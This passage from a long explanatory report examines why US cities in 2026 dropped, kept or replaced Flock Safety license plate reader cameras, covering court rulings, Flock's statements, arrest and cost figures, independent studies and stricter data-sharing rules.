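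In Lexington, the camera identified the wrong vehicle. In DeKalb County, the camera may have read the plate correctly but matched it to an incorrect or outdated insurance record. Better image software would help only with errors like the one in Lexington.

The institute's list shows that such stops happen, but not how often. Even one misread per million scans would mean 20,000 misreads a month, if the campaign site DeFlock The USA is right that the cameras make 20 billion scans a month. Only a small fraction of those misreads would match a wanted vehicle. Officers are supposed to confirm a match before acting on it, so a dangerous stop usually takes a human mistake as well as a software error.

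None of the governments that dropped Flock in January 2026 is known to have done so because a camera misread a plate. But Cumberland, Rhode Island, ended its contract in October 2026 after a false arrest lawsuit related to its plate readers.

### Is it legal to record every driver without a warrant?

Police can usually search Flock's records without asking a judge. The legal dispute is over whether recording every driver and searching the data this way violates the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and often requires police to get a warrant.

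A court first has to decide whether looking up a car's past locations is a "search". The usual test is whether police intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Flock Safety's *Automated license plate readers and the Fourth Amendment* argues that drivers have little privacy on public roads. It cites *United States v. Knotts*, a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court said a car's direction and stops are visible to anyone watching.

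San Jose made a similar argument about California's constitution in its *Reply to opposition to demurrer* (2026), a filing that asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit. The city pointed out that state law requires plates to be "clearly visible." It contrasted plates with sealed garbage and bank records, which people try to keep private.

Opponents reply that a bystander sees a car once, while a database can show where it went for a month. The Supreme Court has accepted a version of this argument for phones. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it ruled that police conducted a search when they obtained cell tower location records. It reached the same conclusion about Google's Location History in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026).

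Lower courts have disagreed about how far those rulings apply to cars. A phone goes almost everywhere with its owner, but a plate reader records a car only when it passes a camera. The main rulings of 2026 were these:

| Date | Case | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, federal court in Virginia | Fourth Amendment | City won |
| October 1 | *United States v. Kyle*, federal court in Oklahoma | Fourth Amendment | Defendant won |
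| October 2 | *SIREN v. San Jose*, California state court | State constitution | City won |
| Late November | Criminal case, federal court in Alabama | Fourth Amendment | Prosecution won |

The Norfolk decision came on the day Watertown's city manager announced he would cancel. Norfolk's cameras had photographed one plaintiff's car 475 times in four and a half months, about three and a half times a day, and the other's 325 times, according to WHRO (2026). The judge ruled for the city because the cameras did not capture the whole of a person's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). But the judge wrote that the answer in Norfolk was "not today," which left room for a different result if surveillance grew.

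The plaintiffs appealed the decision to the Fourth Circuit, and the Institute for Justice, which represents them, still described the suit as active in October. Flock called the decision a "clear and definitive legal win" in *Federal court confirms license plate readers are constitutional* (2026), but "definitive" was too strong given the appeal.

In Oklahoma, a Tulsa County deputy looked up a car in Flock's system when his only ground for suspicion was its California plate. He gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as reasons, though he had seen no violation. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states from a month of data. Judge Sara Hill ruled that the deputy had violated the Fourth Amendment and threw out the evidence. A Flock spokesman said the company expected a higher court to overturn the ruling.

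The Norfolk and Oklahoma decisions do not directly contradict each other. The Norfolk plaintiffs challenged the city's whole camera program, while the Oklahoma defendant challenged one search of records from a much larger network. A higher court could decide that a city may record plates but that police need a warrant to look up a month of someone's travels.

San Jose faces two lawsuits. The ACLU of Northern California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed the state case for two nonprofits, one of which works for immigrants' rights. Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed it, relying on a 2024 appeals court decision about cameras in San Diego, according to KQED's *South Bay Judge Rules San José’s Flock Cameras Don’t Invade Privacy* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that he ignored Supreme Court rulings on how revealing location data becomes when police combine it over time (Nishar and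 Crocker, 2026, *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*). Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026) reports that they have appealed.

Three residents filed the other San Jose case, *Tan v. City of San Jose*, in federal court on April 15, 2026. They want to represent every resident whose car the city's 474 cameras had photographed in the previous year or would photograph later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose* (2026). Menconi (2026) notes in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* that the federal case was still pending when the state judge ruled in October.

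The most recent ruling, by Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama, went against Hill's reasoning. Lewis wrote that Flock provides only "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time." Sanders reports that he refused to consider what the system might be able to do in future.

Reason says courts have almost uniformly rejected these challenges, but the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that recent cases point toward the cameras being unconstitutional (Tokson, 2026, *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*). The Alabama ruling, issued two weeks after he wrote, weakens his case. Reason's summary fits the known results better, but appeals court rulings will matter more than either view. The Sixth Circuit is also considering the question in *United States v. Sturdivant* (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

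So anyone who told a council in January that the cameras were clearly unconstitutional was wrong about the law. The constitutional case against a small system is also weak on its own. Bend's four cameras, for example, could not have captured most of anyone's movements. A small system can still matter, though, because police can combine its records with those of thousands of other agencies, as the Oklahoma search shows.

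A council can drop its cameras without a court ruling. Residents who objected to the city recording innocent drivers were expressing a policy preference, and they were right that the cameras record such drivers.

### Did Flock give people reason to distrust it?

In a September 2025 video interview with Forbes, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, called the camera-mapping project DeFlock "terroristic." DeFlock's founder, Will Freeman, told NPR that the project had only made a website and that it encouraged people to oppose surveillance "legally and respectfully." Flock did not answer when NPR asked why Langley had used the word.

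Publishing the locations of cameras that stand beside public roads is not terrorism. On the most charitable reading, Langley feared the map would help people avoid or damage the cameras. Tokson notes that vandals did attack plate readers in 2026.

Langley later emailed customers that Flock and the police agencies it worked with were under "coordinated attack." He blamed "the same activist groups who want to defund the police." Jim Williams, the police chief in Staunton, Virginia, wrote back to disagree. He said he saw local citizens raising concerns about surveillance, and he called their search for answers "democracy in action." A few days later, Staunton published the exchange in a news release announcing that it was ending its Flock contract, Michigan Public reports.

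Langley's description fits the January decisions poorly, although campaigners coordinated in some places, including Santa Cruz County. Many of the Sunset Valley residents who opposed renewal praised their police. Renée Golder, who helped lead the move to end Santa Cruz's contract, had argued for the cameras in 2023.

Langley's remarks show how he regarded critics, but they are not evidence that Flock's system was unsafe. Flock gave people a much better reason to distrust it when, while the pilots were running, it falsely assured police that it had no relationship with DHS. Cities rely on the company's word about things they cannot easily inspect, such as its security and how it would use its contractual right to disclose data. They had less reason to trust those assurances after Flock had been wrong about something so important.

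Some police came to share that distrust. In September 2026, the police chief in Menasha, Wisconsin, told the city council that Flock's actions elsewhere had "greatly diminished my trust in the company." The council voted 7-1 to stop funding the contract.

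## How much did the cameras help the police?

A council could accept all of these objections and still keep its plate readers if they helped police solve enough crime. In 2023, police made an arrest in only 8.2% of reported vehicle thefts, the lowest rate for any offense in the FBI's data, according to City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. Plate readers can give detectives a lead when a witness saw little of the car, and can alert officers while a thief is still driving a stolen one.

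The cameras help most with serious crimes. Police in Providence used Flock to trace the Brown University gunman, starting with only a description of a car. According to the San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025), plate readers helped with a third of the city's 35 homicides in 2024, and police would not have solved four of them otherwise.

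The cameras are also cheap. Santa Cruz paid $24,000 a year for eight of them, much less than one officer's salary. In *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*, Andrew Wheeler (2026) calls the evidence that plate readers reduce crime "pretty meh" but still considers them a good investment, because a camera repays its cost by helping with only a handful of cases a year. Wheeler is a former police crime analyst and was an expert witness for the residents suing Norfolk over its cameras, so he has no obvious reason to favor Flock.

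### What police told each government

In Santa Cruz, Chief Escalante told the council that Flock had helped his department make 26 arrests from June 2024 to September 2025, Santa Cruz Local reported. That is about 1.6 arrests a month, or one per camera every five months.

The city paid $3,000 per camera per year, or about $32,000 for those 16 months, which is roughly $1,230 per assisted arrest. Nearby Watsonville paid a similar rate of $3,300 per camera per year, based on Lookout Santa Cruz's figures of $132,000 for 20 cameras over two years. Neither city's total includes the time officers spent on searches and alerts.

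Whether $1,230 per arrest is a good price depends on how much an arrest is worth. Wheeler suggests $500 as a low value for help in solving one case. At that value, a $3,000 camera would have to help solve six cases a year to justify its cost, and Santa Cruz's cameras each assisted with about two and a half arrests. If a city valued an arrest at $2,000, the cameras would have been worth more than they cost. This comparison is rough because one arrest can solve several cases, and a camera can help with a case that never leads to an arrest.

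Captain Beekman of the Bend police told the council that the cameras "opened up a broad investigation" into a multi-state operation that defrauded people selling their vehicles. Police recovered at least $35,000 to $40,000 in stolen property, according to The Source. That is more than the $24,000 the city had paid Flock, although the recovered property benefited the victims rather than the city. Beekman's wording also suggests that the cameras not only helped the investigation but supplied its first lead.

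Watertown News reported that Watertown had no cameras yet and that the cases Chief Hanrahan cited had relied on other communities' cameras. Those cases are evidence that plate readers are useful to detectives, but weaker evidence that the city needed eight of its own.

In Mountain View, which ended its contract in February, Chief Canfield said the system had helped investigators in 194 cases (87 commercial burglaries, 65 car burglaries and 42 home burglaries) and had helped police identify or arrest 41 suspects, the Palo Alto Daily Post reported. Data used with other departments also contributed to the arrest of a carjacking suspect in San Francisco and the rescue of a kidnapping victim in San Jose.

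Mountain View had paid Flock $154,650, or about $3,770 per suspect. That is three times the Santa Cruz figure, even though Mountain View counted suspects whom police had identified but not arrested. The difference doesn't prove that Mountain View's cameras worked worse, because they went up in stages and the two departments may have defined help differently.

Police elsewhere have published similar counts. The City of Berkeley's *Annual Surveillance Technology Report* (2025) gives the Berkeley figures, and KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts* gives those for the sheriff's division that polices Saratoga, California.

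| Police | Period | Cameras | Arrests or suspects | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz | June 2024 to September 2025 | 8 | 26 arrests | — |
| Mountain View | August 2024 to early 2026 | Up to 30 | 41 suspects identified or arrested | Help in 194 burglary cases |
| Berkeley | January to autumn 2025 | 52 | More than 50 arrests | 40 stolen vehicles recovered |
| Santa Clara County sheriff, West Valley Division | 2022 to early 2026 | 72 in Saratoga alone | 66 arrests | More than 50 stolen vehicles recovered, help in 5 missing person cases |
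| San Diego | 2024 | — | 208 arrests | 223 stolen vehicles and 10 firearms recovered |

Santa Cruz police reported more than three arrests per camera in 16 months, while West Valley deputies reported fewer than one in about four years. Saratoga is a small, well-off suburb, so a camera there probably records fewer wanted cars than one on a main road into a busier city. Los Altos Hills, which dropped about 40 cameras, is a similar town with the same sheriff.

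### Many of these arrests might have happened anyway

An arrest counts as camera-assisted whether or not police needed the camera to make it. An officer may find a stolen car only because a camera raised an alert. Detectives who already have a suspect's name and address may use a plate sighting to confirm that the car was nearby. In other cases, police would have made the same arrest a week or two later without the camera, so it saved time and perhaps prevented another burglary.

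A department could separate these cases only if it recorded what officers knew before each search and what other leads they had. The totals police gave in Santa Cruz and Mountain View don't separate them. Flock's audit logs can't provide the missing information because they leave out what each search returned.

Santa Cruz's cost per additional arrest depends on how many of its 26 arrests would have happened without Flock, which is unknown. If half would have, the city paid about $2,500 for each additional arrest. If nine in ten would have, it paid more than $12,000.

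Berkeley and San Diego went further. Berkeley reported that its arrests and recoveries "likely would not have occurred without the technology," and San Diego made the same claim about the four homicides. San Diego's claim is plausible, because a homicide detective who has worked a case for months may well know which lead solved it. It is harder to be sure of that for Berkeley's 50 arrests, which were for assorted crimes.

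In comments on a draft of the San Diego Police Department's report, the city's privacy board asked several times how the police had measured their results and whether they had compared the number of searches with the number of arrests. Officers ran more than 140,000 searches in 2024, and the data played a key role in 294 cases, or about one case for every 476 searches. A search that finds nothing takes police a few seconds, but it is still a drawback to residents worried about surveillance.

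A count of arrests can also understate the benefit, because it leaves out thefts that the cameras deterred and suspects whom a plate sighting cleared. The only way to capture those effects is to compare crime in places with and without cameras.

### San Francisco and Atlanta show the limits of before-and-after comparisons

San Francisco's leaders say the cameras helped cause a steep fall in car crime, a claim Rosalsky examines in *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* (2026). Thefts from vehicles fell 78% in the city between 2022 and 2025, compared with 37% across California, according to GrowSF's *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026).

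But San Francisco's plate readers can't have started the sharp drop in crime, because they came in 2024. GrowSF, a local political group, found that the drop began in September 2023, when the city launched an operation against organized theft crews and the people who bought their goods. When only 100 of the planned 400 cameras were up, the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco's new public safety camera technology delivering early results* credited them with helping to "sustain" a fall in crime that had already happened, and they may have done so.

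In Atlanta, Flock's home city, reporters reviewed FBI data for many types of crime and found that the police department's clearance rates had not risen along with its camera network, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). The clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police solve. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* explains that it includes cases in which police could have arrested someone but something prevented it, such as the suspect's death.

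This comparison has the same weakness as San Francisco's. Clearance rates also depend on how many detectives a department has and what else they are working on, and Atlanta's might have been even lower without the cameras. But the result makes a large benefit less likely, since Atlanta has thousands of cameras and long experience with them.

### What do independent studies show?

The two studies with the strongest designs are more than a decade old and tested license plate readers mounted on patrol cars. Researchers randomly decided where or when police would use the readers, so other differences between places should have mostly evened out. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University sent patrols with readers to places with frequent car theft and found no detectable effect on theft. In the other experiment, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), police made more arrests and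 recovered more cars, but thefts did not fall, according to City Journal's summary.

The older experiments tested plate readers on patrol cars, which cover only the roads officers drive. Fixed cameras cover the same road day and night, so they could work better, but the experiments can't show whether they do.

*An evaluation of a major expansion in automated license plate reader* covers a city where police used a grant to put fixed readers on every road in and out. It found reductions in shootings, car theft and property crime after the expansion, but none in violent crime overall. Because it compared crime after the expansion with the trend before it, the reductions could be due to something else that changed at the same time. It also found that investigators may have used the system more than patrol officers did, although patrol officers usually have to respond to the alerts.

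The largest study came out in 2026, after the January decisions. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, studied 216 agencies that switched on their first Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023. They compared changes in car theft at those agencies after the cameras were switched on with changes at agencies that had no cameras or had not yet installed them. The study appears to be the first evaluation of fixed plate reader networks with a national sample. In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams call it the first evaluation of such networks, but *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) had already studied one city's network.

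*ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (2026), a detailed critique by Institute for Justice researcher Matthew West, sets out the results and their weaknesses. The table follows it.

| Outcome in the year after the first cameras | Estimated change | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | Down 11% | Thefts were already falling in the four months before |
| Vehicle thefts relative to other property crime | Down 5.2% | Earlier trends were similar, so this estimate is more credible |
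| Share of vehicle thefts leading to arrest | Up 15.9% | The rise began three months before |
| Typical recovery time, among recovered vehicles | 0.28 days shorter | No improvement across all stolen vehicles |

The method works only if the two groups of agencies would have had similar trends without the cameras. If thefts were already falling faster in the places about to install Flock, something other than Flock was probably involved. Mourtgos and Adams suggest several reasons why arrests rose before the official start date. Pilot cameras may already have been running, or the recorded dates may be wrong, and in either case the cameras could still have caused the rise. But a department may also have bought the cameras as part of a wider push against car theft, which would then explain some of the rise. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

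The 11% figure also depends on giving more weight to agencies in places that had more car theft to begin with. When the researchers weighted all agencies equally or by population, they found no statistically significant change in thefts, as Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) points out. The pandemic and a social media craze for stealing Kias and Hyundais also pushed theft up and down at different times in different cities.

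West's employer is suing over plate readers, but most of his criticisms rest on the paper's own tables, and Mourtgos and Adams had already conceded the one about arrests. West accepts that the 5.2% figure could be credible evidence of an effect. This figure, the best estimate available, suggests a modest benefit. In a city with 200 car thefts a year, it would mean about ten fewer thefts if other property crime stayed the same.

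The 15.9% increase in arrests is small in absolute terms. It would raise the national rate from 8.2 arrests per 100 thefts to about 9.5.

These results apply only loosely to the towns that dropped their cameras in January. The typical agency in the study had 23 cameras after a year, while Santa Cruz had eight and Bend four. Any benefit was concentrated in places with a lot of car theft, so a town like Los Altos Hills has little reason to expect it. The study also examined only car theft in detail, so it can't show how much the cameras helped with the burglary cases in Mountain View.

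### Flock's own figures are much larger

Flock claims far more than the independent research supports. In *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024), Flock Safety said that its technology is used to solve more than 700,000 crimes a year. According to the company's *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve, anyway?*, its employees surveyed customers in spring 2023, combined the answers with FBI data and used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors.

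Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, one of two outside academics who oversaw that study, soon distanced himself from it. He said he "would have done things much differently," Koebler (2024) reported in *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. Nhan had concluded that police departments' records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. This is a serious problem for the 10% figure, because regression can't correct unreliable counts. Other academics had also criticized the research, according to Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime…*.

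In 2026, Flock Safety published a survey with answers from nearly 700 agencies in 43 states. The company's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) estimates that its technology helped with 20% of solved cases in the places it serves. It also estimates that Flock supported about 1 million investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people.

Agencies that kept track of Flock's contribution sent in their counts, and the rest estimated a percentage. Flock then matched the answers to each agency's FBI crime data and extended the results to all its customers. Using the FBI data gives a big city's answer more weight than a small town's, but it doesn't verify either agency's estimate. Police who like the product may also have been more willing to answer the survey. Flock checked that its sample matched its customers by population, but that wouldn't reveal whether the sample favored satisfied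 customers.

Police would probably have solved many of the cases in Flock's 20% without the cameras. If they would have failed in all of those cases, they would have solved 80 cases without Flock for every 100 they solved with it, so adding the cameras would have raised the number of solved cases by 25%. Mourtgos and Adams found an increase of about 16% for car theft, where cameras should help more than with most crimes, and part of that increase came before the cameras. Their data is older and covers only the first year, so the comparison is not exact.

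Flock reports that 42% of agencies said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Mourtgos and Adams write that most recovered vehicles are found by their owners or by someone who comes across them abandoned or crashed. Both statements can be true if agencies counted the technology as "involved" whenever a camera had photographed the car, even if the photograph didn't help anyone find it.

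Flock's chief executive claimed that the technology "solved" 1 million crimes in 2025. Reilly and Schecter (2026), in *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year*, reported that the company's own method did not support this claim, because the million includes investigations in which Flock supplied only a lead, help to neighboring departments, and searches for missing people. Flock describes its figures as "directional estimates rather than audited totals."

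Flock described the work of Mourtgos and Adams more carefully. According to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), the company supplied the installation dates but did not fund the research or shape the results. Flock acknowledges in its summary that arrests were already rising and that the effect was concentrated in places with heavy car theft. It leaves out the 5.2% estimate and the finding that the effect was not significant when all agencies count equally.

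### Saratoga's mayor wanted to keep his cameras

Chuck Page, the mayor of Saratoga, defended the cameras after county supervisors barred the sheriff from using Flock in February. "I'm really pissed," he told KTVU. His city had 72 cameras, which cost about $500,000. The city bought seven, and residents paid for the other 65. By contrast, the people who wrote to Sunset Valley's council wanted their city's cameras removed.

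Page recalled an alert about a stolen car near Highway 85. Deputies stopped the car and found a cache of firearms. Successes like this would be the hardest to replace, because without the camera the deputies would have had no reason to notice the car.

He also argued that thieves take "the path of least resistance," so a city known to have no plate readers will attract more of them. If he is right, Saratoga's cameras had partly been moving crime to its neighbors. That is a good reason for a city to keep its cameras while its neighbors have them, but moving crime would not make the region safer. Studies like the one by Mourtgos and Adams would also overstate the cameras' effectiveness if thefts moved to places without them.

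A Flock spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, told KTVU that dropping the cameras had "real consequences." Lewbel said investigations would take longer, retail theft crews would face fewer obstacles, and an abducted child might not get home. Slower investigations are likely, at least for some crimes, and Santa Cruz's council members accepted this when they proposed ending their contract. The cameras could also help find an abducted child, but such cases are so rare that a small city might go many years without one in which its own cameras mattered. Watertown's city manager had considered almost the same scenario and decided that it did not justify the contract.

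Mountain View's mayor, Emily Ann Ramos, had voted for the cameras to reduce crime but did not expect crime to spike without them. She trusted the police to do their jobs "without every single tool available." Neither Ramos nor Page, who predicted that thieves would now choose Saratoga, had figures to support their predictions.

Police who lose their cameras can still ask a neighboring department to run a search, and more than three quarters of the agencies in Flock's survey said they helped neighbors at least monthly. In February 2026, Capitola still had 10 Flock systems and Watsonville had 37, according to City on Hill Press' *Santa Cruz voted to end its contract with Flock Safety* (2026). Santa Cruz's detectives might still trace a car that passed through either city, but they would no longer get alerts from cameras on their own streets. Campaigners in both cities were pressing to end those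 contracts too, and each cancellation would leave the county's detectives with fewer cameras to draw on.

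## Could the cities have kept cameras under stricter rules?

Yes, and two of them already had stricter rules when they dropped the cameras. Santa Cruz had left both of Flock's lookups by November 2025, and Bend had restricted its system to local searches in December. Those settings blocked the kind of outside search that had caused the trouble, but they could not stop a city's own officers from misusing the system or a court from ordering the release of data. They also came too late to restore trust in Flock.

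### What each rule would change

| Change | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only sharing | Searches by outside agencies | Misuse by the city's own officers, court orders |
| Shorter retention | Reconstruction of someone's past trips | Live alerts, searches for recent trips |
| Required case numbers | Idle or personal searches | Real case numbers entered for other purposes |
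| Outside audits | Misuse that goes on for months | A first improper search, false reasons |
| Tighter contract | Disclosure at the supplier's own discretion | Court orders, breaches the city cannot see |
| Another supplier | Flock's own defaults and conduct | Any risk that comes from collecting the data |
| State law | Weak rules in other cities in the state | Violations nobody detects, federal court orders |

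Local-only sharing blocks the most outside searches, and would have kept all 279 immigration-related searches out of Bend's system. But detectives would lose National lookup, because a department can use it to search other departments' cameras only if it shares its own.

Local-only sharing also makes the audit log short enough to read. Police in Sunriver, near Bend, still have four Flock cameras and have published monthly audits since March 2026. In May, the department's own employees ran all 26 searches, for reasons such as thefts, hit-and-runs and drunk driving, according to The Source's *A close look at Bend PD's updated policy*. Mountain View's log, by contrast, had roughly 600,000 searches by unapproved agencies alone. A resident can read 26 entries in a few minutes but can't tell whether the stated reasons are true.

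The right retention period depends on what police want from the cameras. In the Brown University case, a seven-day limit would have erased any sightings of the gunman's car that were more than a week old when police searched for it. It would have kept any newer ones, and one clear picture of the plate could have been enough. In Abington Township, Pennsylvania, Police Chief Patrick Molloy wanted 30 days so officers could gather older data after opening an investigation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Abington is trying to break its 2028 contract with Flock* compares that with Flock's new seven-day default and the 48 hours the ACLU recommends.

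Shorter retention is also the only setting that limits what a city must hand over under a court order, since the city cannot produce data it has deleted. New Hampshire's three-minute retention rule leaves almost no data to produce.

A required case number gives an auditor something to check, but an officer doing ICE a favor can enter a genuine one.

Contract language matters because Flock holds the data. Michigan Public reports that Hillsborough, North Carolina, announced in October 2025 that it had left Flock over a "good faith belief" clause like the one that worried Watertown.

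A contract's cancellation terms also matter. East Palo Alto, California, signed a three-year renewal in December 2025, and supporters on the council assured residents that the city could cancel at any time if someone misused the technology. But the city has no right to a refund if it cancels, according to the Mountain View Voice.

### Flagstaff and Columbia Heights tightened their settings, then left

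Flagstaff, Arizona, had 36 Flock cameras. Its police chief, Sean Connolly, told the council that he had withdrawn the department from both lookups because a review found "vulnerabilities," according to Security Systems News' *City's break with Flock Safety highlights growing AI privacy debate*. The department kept sharing data with two local agencies and cut retention from 30 days to 14. Its policy also barred federal immigration agencies from using the cameras.

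Those changes removed most outside access, but most public comments at the council's December meeting still raised residents' concerns. Mayor Becky Daggett told NPR that she had first hoped stricter rules would be enough, then realized the community had lost trust in Flock. The council voted unanimously to end the contract. It acted so soon after the changes that there is little evidence from Flagstaff of how well the new settings worked.

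Columbia Heights, Minnesota, a suburb of Minneapolis, had more time to try limits on data sharing. It restricted out-of-state sharing in January 2026, during the large federal immigration operation in the area, and statewide sharing in February. The Northeaster, a local newspaper, reports that residents still worried most that ICE could get the data. After a town hall in May and a work session on June 1, the council voted unanimously not to renew its Flock contract.

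Councilmember Connie Buesgens called the cameras a "great tool" and said they had helped solve crimes over the previous two years. She was angry that the city would lose them because it could not trust the company. Another councilmember, Laurel Deneen, worried that the contract was a "living document" whose terms could change. Limits on sharing would not have answered Deneen's objection, because contract changes could weaken them.

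The decision came partway through a two-year renewal, for which the city had prepaid $45,000. Flock refused to give a refund. The police removed the five movable cameras and covered the seven fixed ones with black trash bags.

Both councils gave up cameras after blocking most outside access to them. That was reasonable if they doubted Flock, because a city cannot inspect the company's software to confirm that a setting works as intended. But they also lost whatever help the cameras provided, without evidence that the new limits had failed.

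### San Diego and San Jose kept their cameras

San Diego's council chose stricter rules in December 2025. The city had about 500 cameras, which cost roughly $2 million a year. Its privacy board had advised the police to stop using them unless the department adopted dozens of new rules. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the recommendations, and Chief Scott Wahl said the department had expanded audits and tightened limits on data sharing, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025).

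A majority of the San Diego City Council voted again in mid-2026 to keep using the cameras, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council could cancel Flock contract following alleged SDPD misuse* (2026). On November 16, the council voted unanimously to end the contract. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that several members had changed their minds around the time it emerged that a San Diego officer might have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim.

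If the allegation is true, stricter sharing rules would not have helped, because the officer worked for the city. More frequent audits can catch this kind of misuse sooner, but they cannot prevent the first search. The stricter rules lasted less than a year, and the case that helped end them did not involve immigration.

San Jose's rules have lasted longer. The city council voted unanimously on March 10, 2026, to keep its 474 cameras but cut data retention from one year to 30 days. The city also banned cameras outside abortion clinics, clinics offering gender-affirming care, consulates and places of worship, and tightened controls on access, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Mayor Matt Mahan said the city had "struck the right balance."

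San Jose's retention change only brought an unusually long period down to Flock's default of 30 days. Local News Matters (2026) reports that Nick Hidalgo, an attorney with the ACLU of Northern California, said he was "encouraged" but wanted outside agencies to get a warrant before any search of the city's data.

In late November, *Why San José Leaders Embrace Flock* (Dodge, 2026) contrasted the city's continued support for the company with departures elsewhere in the Bay Area. The new rules have therefore survived politically, but that is not evidence that they prevent misuse.

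In July 2026, Cleveland's council kept the city's Flock cameras under stricter rules, extending the contract for a shorter period than first proposed and limiting data sharing outside the city. Council President Blaine Griffin called the extension a "transition opportunity" to research safeguards and competing products, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Lewis (2026) reports in *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails* that the council expects to vote on December 7 on replacing Flock with its competitor Axon.

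### What no sharing setting can prevent

A city that shares its data with nobody may still have to hand it over. Investigators can obtain the records with a warrant from a judge or demand them with a subpoena, which often does not need a judge's approval in advance. Immigration officials can issue some subpoenas themselves but need a court to enforce them. Because Flock holds the data, investigators can send their demand to the company instead of the city. A contract can require Flock to notify the city, which may then be able to object in court, though it might lose.

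One-to-one sharing leaves a different gap, because a partner agency may search on behalf of ICE. Written promises, like those in Sonja Brunner's failed motion in Santa Cruz, help only if the partner keeps them. Mountain View required its partners to accept its rules, but one partner was El Cajon, which the state was suing over plate data.

Flock can also change the system. In Eugene, Oregon, the company turned a camera back on after the police had ordered it shut down. The police learned of this from a community member, not from Flock, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board. No sharing setting prevents this, because Flock controls both the settings and the cameras. A city can protect itself by covering the cameras, as Columbia Heights did, or by taking them down.

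### Denver changed supplier, and Albany, California, refused to

In January, opponents of the Flock contracts disagreed about what should come next. Watertown's city manager and the three Santa Cruz council members who proposed cancelling their city's contract mainly blamed Flock and were open to another supplier. Peter Gelblum, who chaired the ACLU's Santa Cruz County chapter, thought data was safe only if the city never collected it.

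They disagreed about where the risk came from. A more careful supplier could avoid Flock's confusing settings and its false statements about DHS. But officers have allegedly stalked people with other companies' readers, and every supplier must obey court orders. Gelblum was right that only uncollected data is completely safe, but the remaining risk may be small enough for a city to accept in return for help with serious crimes.

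On March 31, 2026, Denver's council voted 7-6 for a one-year, $150,000 contract with a new supplier, Axon, which is best known for Tasers and police body cameras. CBS News' *Denver City Council approves contract* reports that Denver got 50 cameras, fewer than half as many as Flock had run there. The price works out to $3,000 per camera, the same as Santa Cruz had paid Flock.

Denver's contract with Axon bars anyone from selling the city's data for commercial purposes or using it to train artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Denver city leaders say new Axon surveillance system adds privacy safeguards*. Requests from outside agencies go to the city attorney, who can challenge them in court. Mayor Mike Johnston promised that no federal agency could get the data "now or ever," according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026). That promise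 was too strong, because a federal agency could win in court.

Denver7's *Denver councilmembers set to vote on Axon cameras* reports that several members of Denver's surveillance task force urged the council to reject the Axon contract. They had first seen it 12 days before the vote. Councilmember Sarah Parady wanted a city ordinance first, because without one the mayor and police would decide whether to expand the system. Councilmember Kevin Flynn answered that the contract had stronger safeguards than an ordinance would. The contract gives the city a direct remedy against Axon but lasts only a year, while an ordinance would also bind the next supplier.

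Councilmember Shontel Lewis objected to Axon's ties to DHS. Switching from Flock to Axon may have made that problem worse for Denver, since a Flock spokesperson has said Flock is the only major plate reader company without a DHS contract. A contract for other equipment does not give DHS access to Denver's plate data, but it gives Axon a reason to keep DHS happy.

The argument in Denver continued after the vote. In December, Focal News' *Denver Councilmembers Push Warrant Requirement for License Plate Surveillance Searches* (2026) reported that a group of council members had proposed making police get a warrant before searching plate data. This rule would cover searches by Denver's own officers, which the limits on outside access do not restrict.

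Axon's system may have safer defaults than Flock's. According to Hansen-White (2026), in *Junction City leaders will delay license plate camera decision*, an Axon representative told the council in Junction City, Oregon, that police must opt in to its national lookup, whereas Flock's customers have to opt out. The representative was giving a sales presentation, but an opt-in default would address the mistake Bend's police made.

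Abington's officials said that only the township could get into the Axon server holding its data. The Source reports that Axon keeps a key to its customers' databases for scheduled maintenance. Both Abington and Bend use Axon's Evidence.com service, so the officials probably meant only that no other police agency could get in.

Albany, California, a small city next to Berkeley, rejected a replacement contract with Motorola on September 8, 2026, three days before its Flock contract expired. Four council members voted against it and the fifth abstained. The plan would have cut the number of cameras from 34 to 24. Albany had looked for suppliers with a public dashboard and a record of transparency, and Police Chief Greg Galliano said the department had built its own standards into the Motorola contract.

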